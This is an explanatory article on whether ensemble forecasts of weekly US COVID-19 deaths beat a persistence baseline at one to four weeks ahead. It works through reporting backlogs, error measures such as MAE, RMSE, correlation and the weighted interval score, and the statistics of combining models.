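# Do ensemble forecasts of epidemic deaths beat a naive baseline at one to four weeks?

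## Weekly death counts, persistence forecasts and ensembles

An epidemic forecast predicts a number that health authorities will later report, such as the deaths that Ohio will report next week. Anyone can check it once the count comes out, because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical condition, unlike a scenario projection, which describes what would happen if schools closed or a new variant took over. More teams produced forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic than in any earlier epidemic, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a combination of them, called an ensemble, in its official communications.

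An ensemble takes a lot of work from a lot of people, so it's reasonable to ask whether it does better than no model at all. The usual baseline is a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest weekly count. Whether the ensemble beats it depends partly on the models and, to a surprising extent, on how the death counts come about.

### From a death to a weekly count

In most of the American evidence, researchers score forecasts against one set of published counts, called a truth series, which Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health department reports. The series recorded cumulative deaths, the running total since the pandemic began. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines incident deaths, those newly reported in a given week, as the total on one Saturday minus the total on the Saturday before.

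The weekly counts group deaths by the date they were reported. If someone died in November and the state added the death to its total in February, the subtraction produces a February death. NHS England instead grouped hospital deaths by the day the patient died. *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method* explains that counts grouped this way start out too low for recent days and can take weeks or even months to fill in. A series by date of report looks complete through its latest week, but that week's count mixes deaths from many different weeks.

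The last update of CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), in March 2021, put the median time from death to report at 23 to 28 days for adults, depending on age, and the delay at roughly two months or more for about a quarter of deaths. These figures come from data sent to CDC and may not match how quickly state totals were updated, so they are only a rough guide. Some of the delay is clerical. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* cites National Center for Health Statistics figures that an automatic system handles about 80% of US death records and people process the rest by hand.

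Backlogs also distort weekly death counts. In February 2021 Ohio's health department announced that it might have missed as many as 4,000 deaths, most of them from the previous November and December. The state's total was 11,856 on Wednesday 10 February, according to CBS News' *COVID-19 In Ohio* (2021). By Saturday 13 February it was 16,340, a rise of 4,484 in three days. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio reports 2,799 new COVID-19 cases, 1,204 new deaths* compared that Saturday's count with a 21-day average of 270 a day, which the backlog had almost certainly already inflated. A persistence forecast made from the raw total the following Monday would have predicted at least 4,484 deaths for each of the next four weeks. On 4 February Indiana had also added 1,507 deaths from an audit of old records, according to a note in *COVID-19 County Statistics*.

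Corrections can also lower a week's count, even below zero, as when a state removes "probable" COVID-19 deaths from its total. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored American forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021 and left out the 11 negative weekly counts in its data.

Johns Hopkins tried to reassign large backlogs of deaths to the correct dates when it knew them, but some spikes remained in the data permanently. A single week can therefore have several death counts, including the one forecasters saw at the time and later revisions. Cramer and colleagues scored all forecasts against the data as it stood on 16 November 2021, and excluded data first published in the previous two weeks because it might still change.

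Whether a forecast is of incident or cumulative deaths also greatly affects how accurate it looks. Suppose a state has had 50,000 deaths and will report 1,000 more next week. A model that predicts 500 new deaths has missed half of them. As a cumulative forecast, the same prediction is 50,500 against an outcome of 51,000, an error of about 1%. The error looks small because nearly all of the cumulative total had already been reported when the forecast was made. Comparisons between an ensemble and a baseline are therefore much more informative for incident deaths, and "deaths" means incident deaths from here on unless otherwise specified.

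### Why deaths come late

Deaths follow infections by several weeks, which is the main reason to hope that a model can beat persistence. CDC's planning values give a mean of about 6 days from exposure to first symptoms, a median of 2 days from symptoms to a test among people who tested positive, and a median of 16 to 19 days from symptoms to death among adults who died. Combining means and medians is a bit rough, but it puts death about 22 to 25 days after infection and 14 to 17 days after the test. The delay varies widely, and for people aged 50 to 64, the middle half of deaths came 11 to 30 days after symptoms began. *Using Random Effect Models to Produce Robust Estimates of Death Rates* drew on 13 sources with data from seven countries and arrived at a somewhat shorter delay of around 14 days from onset to death.

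The lag also appears in national curves, though less consistently. In early pandemic data, *Graphical Trajectory Comparison to Identify Errors in Data of COVID-19* found that deaths peaked 11 days after cases in the United States, 15 in Switzerland, 16 in Austria and 22 in Japan. In Brazil, deaths peaked 23 days before cases. Deaths follow infections, so the Brazilian figure presumably reflects testing or reporting. Reported cases may therefore not be a reliable early signal of deaths.

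Another reason for caution is that a model has to estimate the link between cases and deaths while that link is changing. Based on surveys at American sites in spring 2020, the CDC's best estimate was 11 infections for every reported case, with values from 6 to 24 across the sites. If testing expands, reported cases rise without more deaths to follow. If vaccines reach the elderly first, the same number of cases leads to fewer deaths.

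Still, 24 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data as an input, and the four exceptions included the official baseline and the official ensemble. The lag between cases and deaths also seems to have made deaths easier to forecast than cases. In September 2021 the organisers of the American ensemble cut its case forecasts to one week ahead because longer ones had proved unreliable, but they kept forecasting deaths up to four weeks ahead.

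### What a forecaster knows on Monday

The horizon is how many weeks ahead a forecast looks. In the American system weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and most teams filed on Sunday or Monday. Here is the position of someone who files on Monday 12 October 2020:

| Week | Horizon | Days from Monday to end of week | Death count on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–10 October | latest full week | already over | published, open to revision |
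| 11–17 October | 1 week | 5 | Sunday's reports at most |
| 18–24 October | 2 weeks | 12 | none |
| 25–31 October | 3 weeks | 19 | none |
| 1–7 November | 4 weeks | 26 | none |

"One week ahead" therefore means five days ahead. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* notes the same for the European system, where horizons of one to four weeks meant 5, 12, 19 and 26 days. Under the American rules, a team could also file as early as Tuesday 6 October for the same target weeks, but it would have lacked most of the latest week's data.

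Given the lags in the planning values, people who die between 18 and 24 October will typically have tested positive between about 1 and 10 October, so the forecaster already has most of those cases. People who die between 1 and 7 November will typically not test positive until 15 to 24 October, after the forecast is made. Their infections date from roughly 7 to 16 October, around the time of the forecast. Reporting delay helps a little, since some of the deaths reported in early November will have occurred earlier. But on the whole, a two-week forecast can be based partly on existing data, while forecasting the fourth week requires predicting how the epidemic will develop.

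### The persistence forecast

Write $y_t$ for the deaths reported in the latest full week. The persistence forecast for $h$ weeks ahead is then

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t \quad \text{for } h = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

Some papers call it "naive". The official American baseline used this number as its central prediction and added a range around it, based on how much the count had jumped from week to week in the past. (There are other simple baselines, and the choice between them can change the result.)

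The error of a persistence forecast equals the change in the count. If a state reports 1,000 deaths this week and 1,020 next week, persistence misses by 20. A model that predicts a change of $c$ when the true change is $d$ comes closer than persistence only if $c$ lies between 0 and $2d$. In this example, it has to predict between 1,000 and 1,040 deaths, so a forecast of 1,050 does worse than persistence even though it correctly predicts a rise. When counts change slowly, this range is narrow, and ordinary reporting noise is enough to make a good model miss it.

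If deaths grow by 20% a week from 1,000, they reach 1,200, 1,440, 1,728 and 2,074 over the next four weeks, while the persistence forecast stays at 1,000. By the fourth week, that forecast is less than half the true number, and a model needs little epidemiology to beat it, because any prediction between 1,000 and about 3,150 is closer. If deaths instead fall by 20% a week, they reach 410 in the fourth week, and the persistence forecast is more than twice the true number.

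So persistence should be harder to beat at one week than at four, and in the American data it was. Cramer and colleagues used the weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure for forecasts that come with ranges, where lower is better. The baseline's average WIS was 35.8 at one week and 70.1 at four. The number of models with a lower average than the baseline rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four. The models' scores also worsened at longer horizons, but more slowly than the baseline's.

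Persistence has a second weakness, which is unrelated to how epidemics behave. It bases its forecasts for the next four weeks on a single week's figure, so one bad figure spoils them all. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's large errors tended to follow outliers, such as a big backfill of old deaths, which generally didn't throw off the other models. Some of the margin over persistence therefore probably comes from sensible handling of bad data. That helps users, but it isn't evidence that the models could predict the course of the epidemic. Their ability to do so was limited, since in the fast-moving waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models in general predicted too few deaths on the way up and too many on the way down, as persistence does.

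### Ensembles and forecast hubs

An ensemble forecast combines several models' forecasts for the same place and week. If five models predict 800, 900, 950, 1,000 and 1,900 deaths, the average prediction is 1,110 and the median is 950. Either number can serve as the ensemble forecast, and more elaborate rules give better models more weight.

A forecast hub collects forecasts in a common format so that they can be combined. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the American hub in April 2020. Any team could take part if it used the required format. For deaths, this meant submitting up to 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The hub checked each file, archived it with a time stamp and built an ensemble every week. In a typical week, it received death forecasts from 37 main models. Other groups later adapted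 the design for Germany and Poland, and for Europe as a whole.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub reports that it switched its ensemble from an average to a median in July 2020 and then, in November 2021, to a weighted median of the ten models with the best recent record. It stopped producing death ensembles in the week of 6 March 2023, so the US record on deaths covers a little under three years of one disease. The hub closed to all submissions on 1 May 2024.

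### Three different claims

"The ensemble performed best" may mean that it beat the baseline, its average component, or its best component. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Suppose 1,000 people die in a week. Persistence, which repeats the previous week's count, predicted 980, and three models predicted 850, 940 and 1,090. The models missed by 150, 60 and 90, or 100 on average. An ensemble that takes their mean predicted 960 and missed by 40. It beat its average component and even its best one, but persistence missed by only 20. A team that compared the ensemble only with its components would report a success, even though the ensemble did worse than persistence.

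Beating the average component model is the easiest of the three. A plain average of the forecasts does so almost automatically, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This comparison matters to someone who would otherwise pick a model blindly. Beating the best component is far harder, and it is an odd standard because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. "Best" can mean either the model with the lowest error over the whole period or the model that came closest for each place and week.

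In the American evaluation, the ensemble's mean absolute error was 0.66 times that of the persistence baseline, after adjusting for the difficulty of the targets. The best individual model, UMass-MechBayes, scored 0.67, so anyone who could have identified it in advance would have had almost all of the ensemble's advantage over persistence. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model in the comparison, but it ranked first overall because its forecasts were rarely bad.

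### Backtests and real-time forecasts

In a real-time test, forecasters file their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. The American hub required teams to submit within two days of the forecast date, and outsiders can check the time stamps. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 3,555 submissions, of which 230 were filed or corrected more than a day after the deadline. Each time, the team attested that it was fixing a mistake and had used no later data, so the late filings seem a minor worry.

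In a backtest, researchers run a method on past data as if they were standing at an earlier date. This takes little effort, and for a new method it's often the only option, but the method can end up using information from after that date. For example, the final series may include old deaths that were moved back to the winter in which they occurred, information that no forecaster had that winter. Cramer and colleagues warn in their account of the hub's dataset that anyone who reconstructs an ensemble afterwards needs the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The hub archived old versions of the data for this reason.

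Researchers also choose their inputs, settings and combining rule after they have seen how the pandemic went, and they are more likely to publish the version that worked. This source of hindsight is harder to remove, and using archived data doesn't help. In an intermediate kind of study, researchers take forecasts that teams filed in time and combine them under a new rule. The forecasts themselves are genuine, but researchers still chose the rule with hindsight.

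## What RMSE, MAE and correlation each reveal

The American ensemble made 14,260 state-level death forecasts in the period that Cramer and colleagues evaluated. Comparing it with persistence requires summarizing the forecast errors in a few numbers, and the choice of summary can determine which forecast scores better.

Three common measures are mean absolute error (MAE), root mean squared error (RMSE) and Pearson correlation. Ma and Yang (2021), in *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*, reported all three for models that predict deaths partly from Google searches. With $\hat{y}_i$ for a forecast, $y_i$ for the count it was meant to predict and $N$ for the number of forecasts, the formulas are

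$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

$$r = \frac{\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where a bar means an average over all the forecasts or outcomes. MAE is the average miss, in deaths. RMSE is also in deaths, but it squares each miss before averaging and takes the root at the end, so large misses count for more. Both treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, which may not suit a hospital that fears running short of beds. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. If you plot forecasts against outcomes, it measures how close the points come to a straight line, and any rising line will do, including one that is nowhere near the line of correct forecasts.

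### One wave, three winners

Suppose a state reports 80 deaths in one week, followed by the eight-week wave below. The table compares a one-week persistence forecast with two invented forecasts. One always predicts half the true number, and the other is perfect for seven weeks and then misses by 200 deaths.

| Week | Deaths | Persistence | Half the truth | One bad week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
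| 2 | 130 | 100 | 65 | 130 |
| 3 | 170 | 130 | 85 | 170 |
| 4 | 220 | 170 | 110 | 220 |
| 5 | 260 | 220 | 130 | 260 |
| 6 | 250 | 260 | 125 | 250 |
| 7 | 210 | 250 | 105 | 210 |
| 8 | 160 | 210 | 80 | 360 |
| **MAE** | | 35 | 93.75 | 25 |
| **RMSE** | | 37.4 | 97.5 | 70.7 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The forecast with one bad week has the lowest MAE, the persistence forecast has the lowest RMSE, and the forecast that misses half the deaths has a perfect correlation.

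### What correlation misses

The mean squared error (MSE, the square of RMSE) splits into three parts, which makes it clear what correlation leaves out:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2 + (s_{\hat{y}} - s_y)^2 + 2\,s_{\hat{y}}\,s_y\,(1 - r)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread. The first term measures bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), and the second measures scale (forecasts that vary too much or too little). Correlation affects only the third term. The half-the-truth forecast has an MSE of 9,500, with 8,789 from bias, 711 from scale and none from the third term. Persistence has an MSE of 1,400, and about 1,187 of it comes from the third term, because its forecasts have roughly the right level and spread but are always a week late.

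*Forecast verification*, a guide from an international group of weather forecasters, the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, also warns that correlation ignores bias, so a forecast with large errors can still score well. High correlation is at best a sign that a model could be made useful. If a model always predicted half the true number of deaths, for example, anyone who knew this could double its output and have a perfect forecast. But a forecaster rarely knows the right correction factor in advance, and in an epidemic it can change as testing or vaccination changes.

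A high correlation isn't good evidence of foresight either, because persistence forecasts often have one too. A one-week persistence forecast is the true curve moved one week to the right. The counts in the example range from 100 to 260 but never change by more than 50 from one week to the next, so a high week usually gets a high forecast and a low week a low one. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a persistence forecast also looks misleadingly good on a chart, because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two curves. The error is the vertical gap, which is widest where the curve is steep. They suggest plotting forecasts against outcomes instead, without the time axis.

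A longer lag lowers the correlation. In the example, two-week persistence can be calculated for the last seven weeks, where the correlation drops to 0.37 and the MAE rises to 67. But real COVID-19 waves lasted longer than eight weeks, and the longer the wave, the less a given lag lowers the correlation. In Ma and Yang's national data for July 2020 to October 2021, persistence had a correlation of 0.94 at one week and still 0.68 at four weeks, when its forecasts were off by an average of 3,616 deaths a week.

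A correlation of 0.9 for death forecasts means little unless the paper also reports the figure for persistence. Even beating persistence on correlation may mean little, because a model can do so and still have larger errors. ARGOX-2Step, one of Ma and Yang's component models, had an average correlation of 0.63 across the states at four weeks, against 0.53 for persistence. But its MAE was 45% higher than persistence's (148 deaths against 102), and its RMSE was 55% higher (240 against 155).

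The four persistence forecasts from any one Monday are identical, so they have no spread and the formula for $r$ divides by zero. Researchers therefore have to fix the horizon and calculate the correlation over many forecast dates, as Ma and Yang did.

### Means, medians and backlogs

The number a forecaster should report also depends on whether the forecast is scored by MAE or RMSE. Suppose a forecaster believes that a state has an 80% chance of reporting 100 deaths next week and a 20% chance of clearing a backlog and reporting 400. The best forecast is the median, 100, under MAE and the mean, 160, under RMSE.

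| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 60 | 18,000 |
| 160 (mean) | 96 | 14,400 |

Raising the forecast from 100 by one death adds one to the absolute error in the likely case and subtracts one in the unlikely case. At odds of four to one, this increases the expected error, however large the backlog might be. In general, the median minimizes expected absolute error, because the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, which also depends on how large the possible miss is. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore get different scores just because one reports the median and the other reports the mean.

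The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always predicted the true mean, while the pessimist predicted 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). When the statistician predicted the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a particular quantity such as the median.

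The American hub followed this advice. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained that the hub would score single-number forecasts by absolute error and that teams should therefore report their medians. MAE is thus the fairer measure for hub forecasts. Researchers still often calculate RMSE from such medians, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) defines its RMSE this way. Death counts are more prone to unexpected spikes than drops, so the mean is probably a little above the median most of the time, which would put a median forecast at some disadvantage under RMSE. This is unlikely to matter much in a big evaluation, because Hewamalage and colleagues cite work in which most error measures agreed on the best methods once the sample was large. It might matter when comparing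 two close competitors over 51 places and a year of data.

A more serious problem with RMSE is that a few weeks can determine it. If a forecast misses a backlog of deaths by 4,000, roughly the size of Ohio's in February 2021, that week adds 16 million to the sum of squared errors, as much as 1,600 weeks with a miss of 100. It adds only as much as 40 such weeks to the sum of absolute errors used for MAE. Persistence also carries the spike into its forecast for the following week, which can add a second large error. An ensemble's advantage in RMSE may therefore come largely from a few reporting accidents, so it's worth checking whether its advantage in MAE is similar.

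RMSE is still a reasonable choice if one disastrous miss is worse than many small ones, because squaring gives large errors more weight. *Forecast verification* notes, however, that squaring may encourage forecasters to be too cautious.

### Relative MAE and the skill score

An MAE of 35 deaths is excellent for California in January 2021 and terrible for Vermont, so researchers usually divide by the error of a baseline:

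$$\text{relative MAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}} \qquad \text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A relative MAE below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that equals the baseline and negative for a worse one, with no lower limit. In the eight-week example, the forecast with one bad week has a relative MAE of 25/35, or 0.71, so its MAE is 29% lower than that of persistence. But its skill score is 1 − 5,000/1,400, or −2.57, far below persistence's score of 0.

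A percentage reduction in RMSE isn't comparable to a skill score based on MSE, even when both favor the same model. If a model's RMSE is 20% lower than the baseline's, its MSE is 0.8², or 0.64, times the baseline's, and its skill score is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. So "20% lower error" in one paper and "36% skill" in another may describe the same result.

The baseline's error has to be for the same horizon as the model's. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a popular measure, normally divides the forecast's error by the error of one-step persistence on the data used to fit the model. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that forecasts several steps ahead can then score far above 1, because predicting one step ahead is easier. A MASE of 1.5 for four-week death forecasts therefore doesn't show whether they beat four-week persistence.

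The order of averaging and dividing also matters. If a small state reports two deaths in each of two successive weeks, persistence has an error of zero, and the ratio for that week is undefined. An error of one death isn't much better as a divisor. The usual remedy is to average each forecast's errors over many weeks before dividing.

### Averaging over states

In a hypothetical large state, persistence has an MAE of 200 deaths and the ensemble has an MAE of 100. In a hypothetical small state, persistence has an MAE of 2 and the ensemble has an MAE of 4.

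| | Persistence MAE | Ensemble MAE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Small state | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Ratio of the averages | 101 | 52 | 0.51 |
| Average of the ratios | | | 1.25 |

By the first method, the ensemble nearly halves the error. By the second, it is 25% worse than persistence. Neither calculation contains a mistake.

However, if you instead divide persistence's error by the ensemble's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is again 1.25, so each forecast appears 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, avoids this. Here it is 1, a draw, whichever way you divide. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, a study of product demand forecasts, argued for using the geometric mean to summarise relative MAEs. *Error Measures for Generalizing About Forecasting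 Methods* recommends a geometric mean of errors relative to persistence for tuning a model on many series, and rejects RMSE as unreliable for comparisons across series. With the geometric mean, though, a near-zero error in one place can outweigh bad errors everywhere else.

Which average to use depends on what someone wants to know. Bracher and colleagues defend giving large states more weight. Predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur, they argue, should cost more than predicting 2 when 4 occur, and a percentage error would treat the two alike. For a federal agency that allocates supplies by expected deaths, this seems right. But it doesn't answer whether an ensemble beats persistence in most states. For that, a geometric mean or a simple count of the states where it wins is better. (Scoring the logarithms of the counts also reduces the influence of large states.)

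Cramer and colleagues left forecasts for the whole country and for the territories out of most of their averages. National counts are so large that they would have outweighed the state counts. Several territories reported few or no deaths, so models that covered them would have lowered their average error just by predicting about zero. The relative MAE of 0.66 for the American ensemble therefore covers only the 50 states, and is adjusted for models that skipped some forecasts.

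Pooling states distorts correlation more than it distorts RMSE or MAE. Suppose a large state reports 900 deaths and then 1,100, while a small one reports 5 and then 15. A model predicts 1,100 and then 900 for the large state, and 15 and then 5 for the small one. It gets the direction of change wrong in both, so the correlation within each state is −1. Across all four pairs, however, the correlation is 0.96, because the predictions are much higher for the larger state. A single correlation over all states and weeks is therefore nearly worthless. Ma and Yang avoided this problem by calculating the correlation for each state and averaging the results.

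*Forecast verification* warns that pooling over time creates a similar problem, because the most common conditions dominate the average. If deaths are flat for most of a year, the year's average mostly measures performance in flat weeks, when persistence is hard to beat and a forecast is least needed. Measuring errors in deaths partly offsets this, since those errors tend to be largest near the peaks.

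### Scoring a range

RMSE, MAE and correlation use only a single predicted number for each outcome. Hub forecasts also included prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain the outcome half the time. Bracher and colleagues set out the weighted interval score (WIS) for evaluating such forecasts, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls it the de facto standard in the field.

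The score builds on one for a single interval. If a forecast gives a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1 - \alpha$, its interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0)$$

The first term is the width of the range, and the other two are penalties for an outcome below or above it. WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the absolute error of the median $m$:

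$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The American hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, but one is enough to see how it works. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width is 20, the outcome falls 10 below the range, and 2/0.5 is 4, so the interval score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. If the median is 50, it misses by 20, and

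$$\text{WIS} = \frac{0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 60}{1.5} = 16.7$$

Suppose another forecaster also predicts 50 but gives no range. Bracher and colleagues show that the WIS of a single number is its absolute error, here 20. The forecast with the range has a score about 17% lower. If the outcome had been 50, the single number would have scored 0 and the forecast with the range 3.3. In this example, including the range lowers the score whenever the outcome is more than 5 deaths away from 50.

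A baseline needs prediction intervals before WIS can compare it fairly with an ensemble. A plain persistence forecast predicts that next week's count will equal this week's, and without intervals WIS scores that prediction as if it were certain. An ensemble could score better just because it includes intervals, even if it predicts deaths no more accurately. The result also depends on how the baseline's intervals are built, because a baseline with intervals that are far too narrow or too wide is also easy to beat.

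One check on the baseline is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. The American baseline's 50% intervals contained 51% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 88%, compared with 53% and 90% for the ensemble. The baseline's intervals were thus about as reliable as the ensemble's on average, so it doesn't look like an unfairly weak benchmark.

Coverage alone can't rank forecasts, because an interval from zero to a million would contain every outcome but be useless. WIS therefore penalizes wide intervals. An overall coverage figure can also hide long periods of poor coverage, for instance if the intervals are too wide in quiet months and too narrow during waves. *EpiFlow* makes such periods visible by calculating coverage separately for each date, as the share of places where the interval contained the outcome.

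## Why combining models can reduce error

An ensemble can have a smaller error than its components because some of their errors cancel. Less cancels when the models miss in the same direction at the same time, as models of the same epidemic often do.

### Combining rules

Suppose each of the five models in the earlier example, whose forecasts range from 800 to 1,900 deaths, also has a record from recent weeks.

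| Model | Forecast | Recent RMSE | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 4.0% |
| B | 900 | 100 | 15.8% |
| C | 950 | 100 | 15.8% |
| D | 1,000 | 50 | 63.4% |
| E | 1,900 | 400 | 1.0% |

Model E's forecast pulls the mean up to 1,110, higher than the other four forecasts, while the median is only 950. If a typing error turned E's forecast into 19,000, the mean would jump to 4,530 but the median wouldn't change. The median would be just as unresponsive if E were the only model to predict a real surge. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, found little agreement on whether the mean or the median works better for single-number forecasts.

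Performance weighting gives more weight to models with a good record. A common method weights each model by the reciprocal of its squared recent RMSE, divided by the sum of the five reciprocals. Model D's RMSE is half of B's, so D gets four times B's weight. The weighted average of the five forecasts is 977. A winner-takes-all ensemble uses only D's forecast, 1,000.

These rules are closely related. Wang and colleagues describe a family of weights inversely proportional to the mean squared error raised to a power $k$. With $k = 0$ all models count equally and the forecast is 1,110. With $k = 1$ it is 977, with $k = 2$ it is 991, and as $k$ grows it approaches D's 1,000. Winner-takes-all therefore relies most heavily on past performance. Whoever sets the weights must also choose how many past weeks to use. With a short window, the weights adapt quickly when a different model starts doing well,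 but a few lucky weeks can dominate them.

Hub forecasts consist of quantiles, and the mean and median work for those too, one quantile at a time. Here are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the same five models:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 800 | 900 |
| B | 850 | 900 | 960 |
| C | 800 | 950 | 1,150 |
| D | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| E | 1,200 | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| **Mean** | 890 | 1,110 | 1,422 |
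| **Median** | 850 | 950 | 1,100 |

The median ensemble takes its lower value from B, its middle value from C and its upper value from D, so it matches no single model. Its 50% interval is 250 deaths wide. The mean ensemble's interval is 532 deaths wide, the average width of the five intervals, and E's very wide interval accounts for most of that width.

When models disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a wider forecast than averaging their quantiles. Suppose one model predicts 900 deaths and another 1,100, both with bell-shaped uncertainty and a standard deviation of 50. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast centered on 1,000, still with a standard deviation of 50. Averaging their probabilities gives the same center but a standard deviation of 112, because the disagreement between the models adds to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues point out that diverse models, which usually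 help a single-number forecast, can therefore harm a probability forecast by making it too wide.

### How much error averaging removes

For the mean, it's possible to calculate the benefit exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose there are $N$ models and model $i$ has an error $e_i$, its forecast minus the outcome. The errors average zero over time (the models are unbiased), they all have standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The error of the mean forecast is the mean of the errors, and its variance is

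$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

The square brackets contain $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, one for each model paired with each other model. Taking the square root gives the spread of the ensemble's error:

$$\sigma_{\text{ens}} = \sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{N}}$$

When $r$ isn't negative, you can think of each model's error as the sum of a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$ and a model-specific part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the model-specific part. The table shows the ensemble's spread as a multiple of a single model's.

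| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 28 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the first five models give more than three quarters of the reduction in spread possible with an unlimited number. Adding another 23 lowers the spread only from 0.82 to 0.78. In practice, the correlation varies between pairs of models, but if the spreads are equal, the formula still holds exactly with the average correlation as $r$.

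Shared bias doesn't shrink at all. If every model predicts 100 deaths too few on average, so does their mean, however many models there are. The ensemble's mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{ens}} = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

where $b$ is the shared bias. With a bias of −100, a standard deviation of 100 and no correlation, a single model has an RMSE of 141 and the mean of five has 110. No number of models can bring it below 100. Biases in opposite directions do cancel, so a model that is usually too high can improve an ensemble of models that are usually too low.

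### How similar the American models were

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured the correlation between models' errors in the American hub. They used forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022 and kept models that overlapped with at least one other for a year or more. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted similar models into three groups, the correlation within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95. They concluded that the ensemble contained only a few distinct families of models, which relied on much the same data and methods.

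To show how much accuracy this loses, Dudley and Eisenberg imagined 28 weak models, each with a relative error of 0.95, meaning only 5% better than persistence. They calculated that if the models were unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the ensemble would have a relative error of 0.95/28, or about 0.03. This calculation is wrong, and the mistake remains in the January 2026 revision. Averaging 28 uncorrelated errors divides their *variance* by 28, but it divides their spread only by √28. The same is true of MAE, as long as the error distribution keeps roughly the same shape. The correct relative error is therefore 0.95/√28, or about 0.18, more than five times their figure. That is still far better than any real death ensemble, so their qualitative point holds.

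The corrected formula comes surprisingly close to the actual result. The median model in the American death evaluation had a relative MAE of 0.87. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives

$$0.87 \times \sqrt{0.6 + \frac{0.4}{28}} = 0.68$$

and the real ensemble scored 0.66. This is only suggestive. The correlation comes from case forecasts, and errors in death forecasts may be more or less alike. The American ensemble was also a median for most of the period, the models weren't equally good, and a correlation of errors doesn't register a constant bias that they share. With this many approximations, some of the agreement is probably luck.

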